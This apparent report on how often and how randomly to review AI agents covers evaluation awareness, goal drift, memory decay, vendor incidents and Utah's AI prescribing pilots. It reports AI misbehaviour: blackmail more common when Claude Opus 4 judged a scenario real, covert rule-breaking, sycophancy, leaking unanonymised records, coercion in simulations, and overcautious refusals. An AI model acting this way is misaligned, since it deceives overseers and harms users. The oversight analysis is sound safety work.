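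The distinction between breakthroughs and breakdowns is harder to apply to AI agents. Using agents to search for a faster algorithm resembles the breakthrough case, and using them to run a payment system resembles the breakdown case. But Ball and Knoepfle assume that everyone notices a breakdown and that it ends the project. An agent that has been leaking customer data for months may seem to be working normally, so its operator may not expect the project to end early.

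Timing also depends on what the firm can still offer after a review. Cetemen and colleagues consider a single interim review of someone who works for limited pay and values the chance to continue. In their model, a very early review does harm because it produces too little evidence, while a very late one leaves little future work to offer as a reward. For a developer on a six-month project, continued access to a powerful agent is such a reward, but a firm that waits until the last week to review has almost none left to offer.

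### Does deterrence work on an AI agent?

Every result about incentives assumes a party that anticipates checks and has something to lose. The parties involved with the example agent differ a lot in both respects.

The theory clearly applies to the developer and to the supplier, which could lose a large contract. If the supplier has 99 times as much to lose as to gain, a reviewer who catches every violation would need to check only 1% of the time to deter it. An outsider who hides instructions in a web page may anticipate checks but lose nothing if caught. The loss b is then 0 and the threshold is 100%, so the firm can't deter these attacks and needs to block them.

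The agent itself is the hardest case. Even if it could work out when a review was likely, it is unclear what it would lose by failing one. Narrower permissions penalize a developer who wants to finish a job, but they matter to the agent only if they obstruct some lasting aim it has.

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

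Models also behave differently when they judge that they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study of simulated company scenarios by Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This is a correlation, and the runs may have differed in other ways. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence. Making models more aware that they were being tested reduced covert rule-breaking, and making them less aware increased it.

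Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, so the percentages are probably out of date.

A model that behaves well when it recognises a test is responding to a check it can see. Deterrence by random review would require it to behave well because an unseen check might come, and these findings don't show that. They could even mean that the firm learns less from visible tests than it seems to, because the model's conduct in ordinary work stays the same. A better experiment would tell agents about different review rates during otherwise identical work and measure whether their conduct changed.

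The theory can also apply during training. Suppose a developer trains a model with rewards, checks a random share of its attempts and penalises any violation it finds. If violations earn more than compliance on average, training will tend to reinforce them. The formula for the threshold is the same, with rewards in place of gains and losses, and the model doesn't need to anticipate checks or penalties. But the checks have to be hard to recognise, or training may teach the model to comply only when it recognises one.

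A firm might also plan for a strategic agent without believing that it has one. Avenhaus and Krieger note that reliability engineers sometimes use inspection games for equipment, assuming that it will fail at the worst possible time. This is a reasonable precaution where a single failure would be disastrous, but random timing makes ordinary mistakes take longer to find.

Advocates of random checks can reply that a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agent goes wrong, even if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour. An estimate from checks on a fixed schedule may be biased. Suppose all ten of the example agent's bad actions happen during a billing job on the last day of the month, and the firm always reads the logs for only the first three days. It will never find any of them, even though nobody is hiding anything.

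If the firm reads three randomly chosen days of a 30-day month instead, it will include the billing job about one month in ten. Its estimates will be right on average, though far off in any single month. The firm still has to correct them for the bad actions its reviewers miss.

This reply is strongest for audits of completed work, because the audited actions contain no signs of a test for the agent to recognise. Such audits also give the example firm much of the benefit of randomness without random review dates. If the firm audits on the last day of every month and picks actions at random from the whole month's log, no month goes by without an audit.

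## Drift in language-model agents and the length of the interval

Secret and random review dates are useful when somebody reacts to being checked. But many of an agent's faults arise regardless of when the next review is due, such as when its notes go out of date, its supplier changes the model, or it drifts from its instructions during a long session. To calculate how often to check for these faults, a firm needs rough estimates of how often they start and how much damage they do each day.

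### Five kinds of drift and their speeds

| What changes | How fast |
|---|---|
| The agent stops following its instructions during a long session | Minutes to hours, often within 5 to 30 steps |
| Its stored memory loses facts or keeps outdated ones | Dozens of sessions, so days to months |
| The supplier or the firm changes the model, its settings or its prompt | At once, whenever an update arrives |
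| Its tools or data change | At once for each change, but weeks for many small ones to add up |
| Users give it wider work | Weeks to months |

The model an agent runs on can change without anyone deciding to change it. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) quotes a user of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, who found that it switches to a backup model after an empty reply, with "no error, just the wrong model answering".

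OpenClaw also shows how quickly an agent can gain tools. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), it started in November 2025 as a relay for WhatsApp messages. Within about ten weeks, community add-ons let it run shell commands, operate a browser and control smart-home devices. A review in the first week would not have covered these capabilities, which made the agent far more dangerous.

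Users expand an agent's work more slowly. Claude Code users with about five months' experience relied on fully automatic approval twice as often as newcomers.

Weekly reviews are too infrequent to catch an agent that forgets a rule within the hour. The firm has to handle this problem in software, for example by restarting long sessions, and can use reviews to check that the software works. A planned change of model or tools has a known date, so it can trigger a review. Reviews at fixed intervals are most useful for slow changes, which have no date, and for sudden, unannounced ones.

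### Drift within a session

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before anything else) set its goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the models received emails and news articles that contained arguments for the opposite goal but no instruction to switch.

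The drift score is how far the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal falls under pressure. If that share is 80% in a run without pressure and 60% in a run with it, the score is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was their one and only goal.

In a harder test, Arike and colleagues told the agent to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to its main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters on the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64, when the session contained over 90,000 tokens (word fragments). Meaningless filler of the same length caused much less drift, so length alone doesn't seem to be the main cause. The researchers suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier actions, but most of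 the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the same kind of pressure, all stayed at or near zero drift for 30 quarters. They did much worse when they took over a fund that had already drifted under GPT-4o mini. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini carried on in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it, and only the two GPT-5 models consistently recovered. Most models recovered from the same treatment in a second simulation, where the agent set the order of an emergency-room queue, so the effect depends a lot on the task.

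This matters to a firm that upgrades its model mid-job, because the new model takes over the old one's session history. Changing the instructions midway may not work either. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Starting a fresh session should avoid both problems.

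Coding agents drift in more realistic work too. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put a rule in a project's instruction file, then made 12 programming requests while comments in the code argued against the rule. One rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check. GPT-5 mini followed it at first, but by the ninth request was breaking it in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept to that rule but broke others under similar pressure.

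Most of this drift was towards more security or privacy than the rule allowed, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way. It violated its instructions by passing on user records without anonymising them when code comments argued that full data was more useful. Anyone who can edit the code can write such comments. A reviewer who looked only at the first request might have found nothing wrong, so an auditor with limited time should read the later parts of long sessions.

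Agents seem to stop following rules that forbid something sooner than rules that require something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested 12 models. One model obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 20% at the 25th, but it included a required incident number every time. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly all its rules throughout.

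*Governance Decay* (2026) examined compaction, in which software summarises the earlier part of a long session to save space. Compaction tended to preserve strong general norms and erode rules specific to a deployment, so a ban on deleting tables may last longer than a ban on bullet points. At the example firm, the eroded rules might include never touching the billing tables. Keeping such rules out of the text to be summarised is a simple defence, but it works only for rules that somebody has written down.

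Newer models therefore resist direct pressure much better, but they can still inherit drift from a session's history or lose a rule as the session goes on. The fund and coding experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages are weak evidence about the newest models.

### Memory and long deployments

Tests of memory cover more recent models. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 sessions with one agent and at ten points asked it questions with known answers. They compared ten memory systems and six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. If each of the example firm's 100 monthly tasks is one session, 50 sessions take about two weeks.

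How much the agent forgot depended heavily on how it stored its memories. With a running summary, GPT-6 Luna had lost 56% of the facts by the last session, and Haiku 5.5 had lost 60%. A simple searchable archive lost nothing, but accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 37 percentage points for GPT-6 Luna and 29 for Haiku 5.5, because the search increasingly returned similar but irrelevant entries. When Haiku 5.5 managed its own notes, it lost only 1% of facts and gave an outdated value for only 4% of those that had changed.

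*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes cases in which an agent acts on an old version of a fact even though the current version is available to it.

Changing the model can also damage an agent's memory. One system that repeatedly rewrites its notes lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts when it switched between two versions of Claude Haiku than in a matching run without the switch. Searchable archives were almost unaffected. A firm that upgrades its model should therefore test what the agent remembers as well as what the new model can do.

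The agents usually gave fluent answers even when the fact was missing, so a user might not notice anything wrong. They also did worse on tasks that depended on the fact, such as writing an email to "my gym", than when Zhu and colleagues asked for it directly. A reviewer who only asks the agent direct questions will probably overestimate how well it works.

All 50 sessions were simulated, so they did not measure weeks of real use. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) came closer to a long deployment with Emergence World, a simulated town in which agents run continuously for weeks. Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson* (2026) reports that a town of Grok 4.1 Fast agents collapsed into violence within four days. Claude agents committed no crimes on their own but adopted coercive tactics when they shared a town with other models. These results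 are some evidence that agents can change one another's behaviour over days, but they can't be used to estimate a coding agent's fault rate.

There is little evidence from real deployments. *Springdrift* (2026) followed a single agent for 23 days, 19 of them in operation, and describes its evidence as limited. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports a 42% fall in task success, but this is a projection from a simulation. A firm that wants to know how often its own agent goes wrong will mostly have to rely on its own count of errors.

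### How long faults lasted at OpenAI and Anthropic

Public accounts of faulty updates give some idea of how long detection takes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

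Three days is quick, but OpenAI had not acted on an earlier warning from some of its expert testers, who said the model felt slightly off. It launched the model anyway because its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. The automated tests didn't measure sycophancy, and asking users what they like is a poor way to detect flattery.

Anthropic took much longer to find three faults in August and September 2025. The first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic later raised that to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The other two corrupted Claude's choice of words, sometimes putting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

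Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates the first user complaints to early August. The complaints looked like ordinary variation, and Anthropic began to investigate only in late August, when they became more frequent and persistent. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) credits detailed user reports with helping the company identify and isolate the faults.

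Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code, an AI agent, worse in spring 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the agent's record of why it had taken earlier steps, and a new line in the prompt limited the length of its messages. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and staff who used the product. Weeks of testing found no problem with the prompt line, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop.

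| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophantic update | 24 April 2025 | 28 April (rollback began) | 4 |
| Claude: requests to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: faulty word selection (Haiku 3.5) | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
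| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: prompt line on length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The last column includes the time needed for repairs, so the problems were discovered somewhat earlier. The 34 days are a special case because Anthropic had announced that change and spent the time deciding it was a mistake. Nolan (2026) reported the complaints in the Fortune article *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its explanation.

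Anthropic says that users' reports were essential in both of its cases. That is a good reason for a firm to make complaining easy, but complaints reveal a fault slowly when only a few requests go wrong. A customer's monthly review would often have come too late as well, with about a 13% chance of falling within a four-day fault and a 50% chance of falling within the 15-day one.

### Calculating the interval

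Reviewing more often costs more but finds faults sooner. Suppose each review costs c, new faults start at an average rate of L per day, and each fault does h of harm per day until somebody finds it. If the firm reviews every T days, it spends c/T a day on reviews. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two reviews, so it lasts T/2 days on average and does hT/2 of harm. The total cost per day is

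c/T + L × h × T/2

The first part falls as T grows and the second part rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c / (L × h))

Suppose a review costs the example firm $100, a fault starts every 50 days on average (L = 0.02), and each fault costs $400 a day. The best interval is then √(200/8), or five days.

| Days between reviews | Reviews, per day | Harm, per day | Total, per day |
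|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $4 | $104 |
| 2.5 | $40 | $10 | $50 |
| 5 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| 10 | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| 30 | $3 | $120 | $123 |

If faults started four times as often, or did four times as much harm, the best interval would halve to 2.5 days. The interval changes less than proportionally with these estimates because it depends on their square roots. Reviewing twice or half as often as the best schedule adds only 25% to the total cost, but reviewing monthly roughly triples it.

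The rate of 0.02 a day is hypothetical but not absurd. Anthropic disclosed six harmful changes in the 258 days from 5 August 2025 to 20 April 2026, or about 0.023 a day. This figure overstates the usual rate, because the period begins and ends with an incident and few customers would have encountered all six. But it also leaves out faults that start inside the customer's own firm.

So far the reviewer finds every fault. If the reviewer has a catch rate of d, each review misses the fault with probability 1 − d, and every miss adds another T days. On average there are 1/d − 1 misses before the fault is found, so the mean delay is

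T/2 + T × (1/d − 1) = T × (1/d − 1/2)

At d = 0.5 the delay is 1.5 intervals instead of half an interval. Even at the best review interval, about 2.9 days, the total cost rises from $40 to about $69 a day. The firm would do better to pay for more careful reviews. A review that caught everything would be a better buy than the careless $100 review at any price below $300.

The calculation also assumes that a second review is as likely to find a fault as the first. Anthropic's tests in 2025 were not sensitive enough to detect the faults, and running the same tests twice as often might not have helped.

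### Regular or random timing for accidental faults

If reviews happen at random, with the same chance every day, as in the example firm's daily draw, an accidental fault takes twice as long to find on average as it would under a fixed schedule. With an average of T days between reviews, a perfect reviewer finds the fault after an average of T days instead of T/2.

The firm can compensate by reviewing more often. With the same figures, the best random schedule averages one review every 3.5 days and costs about $57 a day, 41% more than the regular one. The extra spending buys deterrence, which is no use to a firm that has nobody to deter.

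A little randomness is much cheaper. For any pattern of gaps between reviews, the average delay is

(T/2) × (1 + variance of the gaps / T²)

If the firm draws each gap at random from between 2.5 and 7.5 days, the average gap is still five days and the average delay rises only from 2.5 days to 2.7. A developer could still count on 2.5 days without a review, but couldn't predict when the next one would come after that. This seems a sensible compromise for a firm that worries mostly about accidents and only mildly about its staff.

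The difference between random and regular review timing also shrinks when reviewers miss more faults. If T is the average interval between reviews and d is the chance that a review catches a fault, the average delay is T/d for random reviews with a constant hazard rate and T × (1/d − 1/2) for a regular schedule. Random timing makes the delay 33% longer at a catch rate of 50%, but only 7% longer at the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers achieved, because most of the delay then comes from reviews that miss the fault.

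### Days or actions

The formula gives an interval in days, but the firm may do better to count actions. The example agent takes about 333 actions a day, so five days is about 1,700 actions. If the agent starts working ten times as fast, and new faults and daily harm both rise tenfold, the best interval falls from five days to half a day, which is still about 1,700 actions. A firm that counts actions therefore doesn't need to revise its schedule whenever the agent's workload changes.

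Some direct evidence supports basing the review interval on work done rather than time elapsed. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that each additional function (a self-contained piece of code) an agent wrote in a session lowered its odds of following an instruction by about 5.6% on average. The number of functions predicted compliance better than the number of minutes or turns. The decline was uneven. Among runs with any lapse, the median first lapse came at the fourth function, and the agents often followed the instruction again afterwards.

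Counting actions is a poor way to time reviews for changes that come from outside. A supplier's update arrives on the same day whether the agent is busy or idle, and a password the agent has leaked stays exposed even if the agent never acts again. The example firm could therefore review after 1,700 actions or two weeks, whichever comes first. Counting tasks makes more sense for faults that arise at the start of a task, such as a misunderstood request.

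### Turning cheap measurements into a trigger

A human review costs the firm $100, while an automatic test may cost very little. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends repeatedly giving a model the same test questions, or a matched rotating set. It also recommends recording the model version, tools, memory settings and prompt behind each result, so that people can tell when an old result no longer applies.

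Suppose the firm gives its agent 100 test tasks every night. It normally passes 90, with a standard deviation of three. A lasting fall to 87 would be hard to see on any one night, but a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart can detect it by adding up the shortfalls. The statistician E. S. Page proposed the method in 1954. Each night the firm calculates

new total = old total + (90 − tasks passed) − 1.5

and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The 1.5 is an allowance that keeps pulling the total down while the agent is working normally. When the total reaches a threshold, say 12, a person reviews the agent. If the agent passes 88, 86, 87, 85, 87 and 86 tasks on six nights, the total goes from 0.5 to 3, 4.5, 8, 9.5 and 12, so the sixth night triggers a review.

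A lower threshold detects a fault sooner but causes more false alarms. These are approximate averages if the nightly scores follow a bell curve:

| Threshold | Nights between false alarms | Nights to detect a fall to 87 | Nights to detect a fall to 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 118 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 336 | 8 | 3 |
| 15 | 930 | 10 | 4 |

A rule that used only the latest score, and gave false alarms as rarely as the threshold of 12 does, would take about 25 nights to detect a fall to 87.

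At the example firm's prices, a low threshold is clearly better. Lowering it from 12 to 9 adds about two false alarms a year, which cost $200. If each of the year's seven or so faults reduced the score to 87, finding them two days sooner would save over $5,000. A company with hundreds of agents, each with several charts, might reasonably choose a higher threshold, because its reviewers would otherwise get false alarms every day and start to ignore them.

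The firm could chart complaints in the same way. The early complaints Anthropic received in August 2025 were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The method is designed to separate small, lasting changes from such variation, so it might have led to an earlier investigation, though nobody can tell without the complaint figures.

A chart can show changes only in what the tests measure. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so it had no sycophancy results to chart. If each nightly task made a single request, a fault in 0.8% of requests would affect, on average, fewer than one of the 100 tasks. The tests also need to run on a copy of the working agent that includes its accumulated memory, because a fresh copy would pass every night while the real agent forgot its customers' instructions. The firm therefore still needs a regular human review, which it can make less frequent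 if the chart proves reliable.

### When the formula fails

A firm rarely knows its fault rate. If it found three faults last year, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to nearly nine a year. Setting the interval for a rate of three would still put costs only about 15% above the minimum if the true rate were at the high end of that range, and 33% above if it were at the low end. More seriously, the firm can count only the faults it found. If its reviewers miss a whole category, the formula will give an interval that is too long, and the lack of discoveries will make that interval seem right.

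Harm may also grow the longer a fault lasts, as when an agent builds new work on a wrong figure. If the daily harm starts at zero and rises by $400 each day, the best interval becomes the cube root of 3c/(L × 400), or about 3.3 days. Errors that spread from one system to another can grow faster still, so the firm needs to check before they spread. An irreversible loss, such as a deletion without a backup, is complete before any review, so no interval is short enough to prevent it.

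The formula also assumes that faults are equally likely to start on any day, but a new model version may introduce several at once. Kosmas and Ergun (2023), in *When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities*, analyse a similar problem for the US Food and Drug Administration, which cannot see a factory's condition between inspections. They prove that, in their model, the inspector only has to compare inspecting now with inspecting one period later, rather than plan a whole schedule.

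The example firm can make the same comparison each morning. Five days after a review, there is about a 10% chance that a fault is running, so waiting another day costs about $40 in expected harm. The firm should review the agent then, because $40 is also the average daily cost of the best schedule. The same limit applies after a change. If a new model version has a 10% chance of introducing a $400-a-day fault, the firm should review the agent as soon as there is enough new work to examine, even if the last review was yesterday.

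## Utah's prescribing pilot and rules that tie review to experience or change

Reviewers can check a system closely while it is new and less often as its record grows, rather than on a fixed schedule. Utah is testing this approach with AI systems that prescribe medicine. On 5 October 2026, the state approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments.

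*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision after it is made. Physicians then check only a weekly sample.

The state has also allowed two companies' AI systems to renew prescriptions. Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026 and covers about 190 common drugs. Legion's covers only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as antidepressants. The table's last column applies the rule of three to each pilot's first two stages.

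| Pilot | Physician approves before issue | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks | Highest error rate consistent with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla: new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample | 3%, then 0.6% |
| Doctronic: renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | 1.2%, then 0.24% |
| Legion: psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | 1.2%, then 0.24% |

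It is reasonable that Nolla has the shortest period of close review, even though it starts treatments, which is usually a harder decision than continuing them. A mistake with a skin cream will rarely do serious harm, while Doctronic's list includes blood thinners and a drug for irregular heart rhythms.

Doctronic's row comes from the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. Other accounts describe more or less review. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, says that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The agreement lists about nine classes, so physicians would review around 2,250 renewals before the AI could act alone in all of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*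 says the company will review only 10% of cases in the second stage, although the agreement requires review of every case. If physicians checked 100 of that stage's 1,000 cases and found no errors, the results from that stage alone would rule out only error rates above 3%. If they checked all 1,000 and found none, the results would rule out rates above 0.3%.

Counting patients by drug class is much safer than counting them across all drugs together. With about 190 drugs, 250 patients would average fewer than two per drug. A drug that makes up one renewal in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of not appearing among the first 250.

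### What 500 clean patients can rule out

If physicians find no errors among Nolla's first 500 patients, the true error rate is probably below 0.6%, assuming they recognise every error. If they recognise only three-quarters of errors, the limit rises to 0.8%.

A rate of 0.6% would be tolerable for most errors with an acne cream, but it is much less reassuring for a rare, serious harm. For example, doctors generally avoid prescribing some acne creams during pregnancy, and a patient may not know that she is pregnant or may answer the question wrongly. If one patient in 1,000 suffered a serious harm, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 did. A service that went on to treat 20,000 patients would then harm about 20 of them. Physicians would need to follow about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

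A review of decisions can also miss harm that shows up later. Acne creams often take weeks to work, and side effects can take time to appear. If 500 patients signed up in the first two weeks, Nolla could reach its lightest stage of review before anyone knew how the first patients were doing. Requiring a minimum time in each stage, as well as a minimum number of patients, would prevent this. The example firm could use the same rule for a coding agent whose mistakes appear only when customers use the software.

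Close review during a stage also affects that stage's results. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, records no serious safety incidents. At that time, a licensed practitioner had to authorise every prescription. The result is encouraging for the AI and practitioner working together, but it is weak evidence of what the AI would have done alone. How often the practitioner had to overrule the AI is better evidence.

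### Agreement with a doctor as a pass mark

Under its agreement, Doctronic will measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but the agreement sets no pass mark. In April 2026 the state said that Doctronic had to show "consistent safety" before it could move to the second stage, which leaves a lot to judgement. The Utah Office of AI Policy does set thresholds for Legion, which needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

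The system therefore passes the first stage with at most four disagreements, and the second with at most nine. If disagreements are independent, these are its chances:

| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first stage | Chance of passing the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost none |

The first pass mark is fairly weak, because a system that physicians disagree with in 2 of every 100 cases has a 44% chance of meeting it. The second separates good systems from mediocre ones much better, but it applies after the prescriptions have gone out, so a mediocre system would probably fail only after hundreds of patients had received its decisions.

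Doctronic would have failed Legion's test on the figures from its first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. The figure rises to 97% if a case counts as sound when either physician approved it.

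Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article by the physician Azra Bihorac, reports that the company has publicly cited 97% agreement with doctors. That figure is generous because a second opinion was sought only when the first physician hesitated, so second opinions could only raise the score. A second physician might have disagreed with some of the approvals too. The 91% may be too harsh, though, since asking for more information doesn't mean that the renewal was wrong, and the second physician usually disagreed with the request.

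Careful doctors sometimes disagree about a patient, so even an excellent AI could fail to reach 98% agreement. An inattentive reviewer could also let a flawed AI pass. Suppose 5% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer notices only 13.6% of those, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. The reviewer would disagree with fewer than 1% of recommendations, and the AI would have a better than 80% chance of passing both of Legion's stages.

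Physicians should do better than that, but an agreement rate can't confirm it, because a reviewer who approves everything also gets a perfect score. Utah could plant some unsafe test cases among the real ones and require reviewers to catch most of them before counting their agreement as evidence. The reviewers' employer also matters, because Doctronic gains when it moves to a stage with lighter review, and its own physicians produced its early figures.

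The state has started an independent review. According to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians are carrying it out. The article also cites figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. The disagreement rate depends on how many renewals they reviewed, since 13 is 0.6% of all the requests but a little over 2% of 600.

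### When a good record stops applying

A system's record is evidence of how that version performed on the work it was doing at the time. Doctronic's physicians judged that the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and the company told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. The cases judged too cautious make up about 9% of all requests. If the AI began approving them, about one in nine of its approvals would be of a kind it had never approved while physicians were building its record. These would also be borderline cases, where mistakes are more likely.

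Tuning the system may still be right, because an overcautious AI wastes doctors' time and delays treatment. But physicians should review the newly approved kinds of case as if the pilot had just started. The other renewals could stay at the lighter stage of review.

The mix of patients can change even if the software doesn't. Early users may be unusually healthy or comfortable with technology, and later ones may learn which answers lead to a quick renewal. Suppose 90% of patients resemble the early users and have an error rate of 0.2%, while the other 10% are a new group with an error rate of 5%. The overall error rate would be only about 0.7%. A random weekly sample of 20 patients would include two from the new group on average, so physicians would have about a 10% chance each week of seeing an error from that group. If they picked ten of the 20 from the new group, the chance would rise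 to about 40%.

Some mistakes happen because neither the AI nor its reviewer has the necessary information. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who point out that public documents don't show whether Doctronic's AI can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some drugs on its list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests to be used safely. A physician who reviews only what the AI gathered could agree with it every time and still miss a patient whose last test was abnormal. More reviews of the same kind wouldn't help with this problem, but checking some cases against the full medical record would.

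The later samples are also small. If Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month and one each month was dangerous, reviewers checking 5–10% of them would take 10 to 20 months on average to find a dangerous one, and the original agreement lasts only 12 months. Sampling at this level can detect a large rise in ordinary errors, but the state has to rely mainly on the AI's automatic referrals to a doctor, pharmacists, and complaints to catch rare dangerous ones.

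### Moving back a stage

US transport regulators raise the drug testing rate for a whole industry after one bad year, and Dodge's factory plan returns to full checking after a single fault. Utah's published terms for Doctronic set out clear steps for reducing review but no comparable rule for restoring it. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement becomes void. Either side can also end the agreement at any time for any reason.

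Officials may hesitate to end the pilot over a moderate problem. A milder option is for the director of the state's AI office to amend Doctronic's protocol in writing. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce says it has "absolute authority" to modify or cancel the pilot if Doctronic misses safety benchmarks. This authority lets the state tighten review but doesn't specify when it should.

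Nolla has more control over changes to its oversight. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties, including Nolla, to sign any amendment to its protocol. Unless the protocol already provides for a return to closer review, the state would need Nolla's agreement to add that provision.

However, the newer contract is stricter about liability. It bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical harm from the AI's decisions, whereas Doctronic's terms cap damages and require arbitration, according to a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Greater liability should help deter violations, but it doesn't reveal honest mistakes.

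Before a firm loosens review, it can write a rule for when to tighten it again. For Doctronic, the rule might be that if two physicians both find a renewal unsafe, physicians return to approving every renewal in that class of drug until 50 in a row are sound. Based on the figures up to September, this would have happened at most 13 times in nine months, adding no more than 650 approvals if the reviewers found nothing else wrong. Fifty clean cases rule out only error rates above about 6%, so the rule would detect a serious failure in one class but not a subtle one.

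### Changes that require a new assessment

Patient counts don't show whether the product has changed. European and American rules address this by requiring a new assessment after certain changes, but they differ in how they decide which changes count.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to assess a system before selling it and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. For example, a provider would need a new assessment before turning a tool for ranking applicants into one for choosing whom to dismiss.

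This test is based on the effect of a change, not its size. A one-line edit that disables human oversight would count, while replacing the entire underlying model might not if the provider had planned and documented it. That seems sensible, but the provider usually decides whether a change counts. For most high-risk uses, providers also carry out the assessment themselves, so a company that wants to avoid the work has some discretion to call a change minor.

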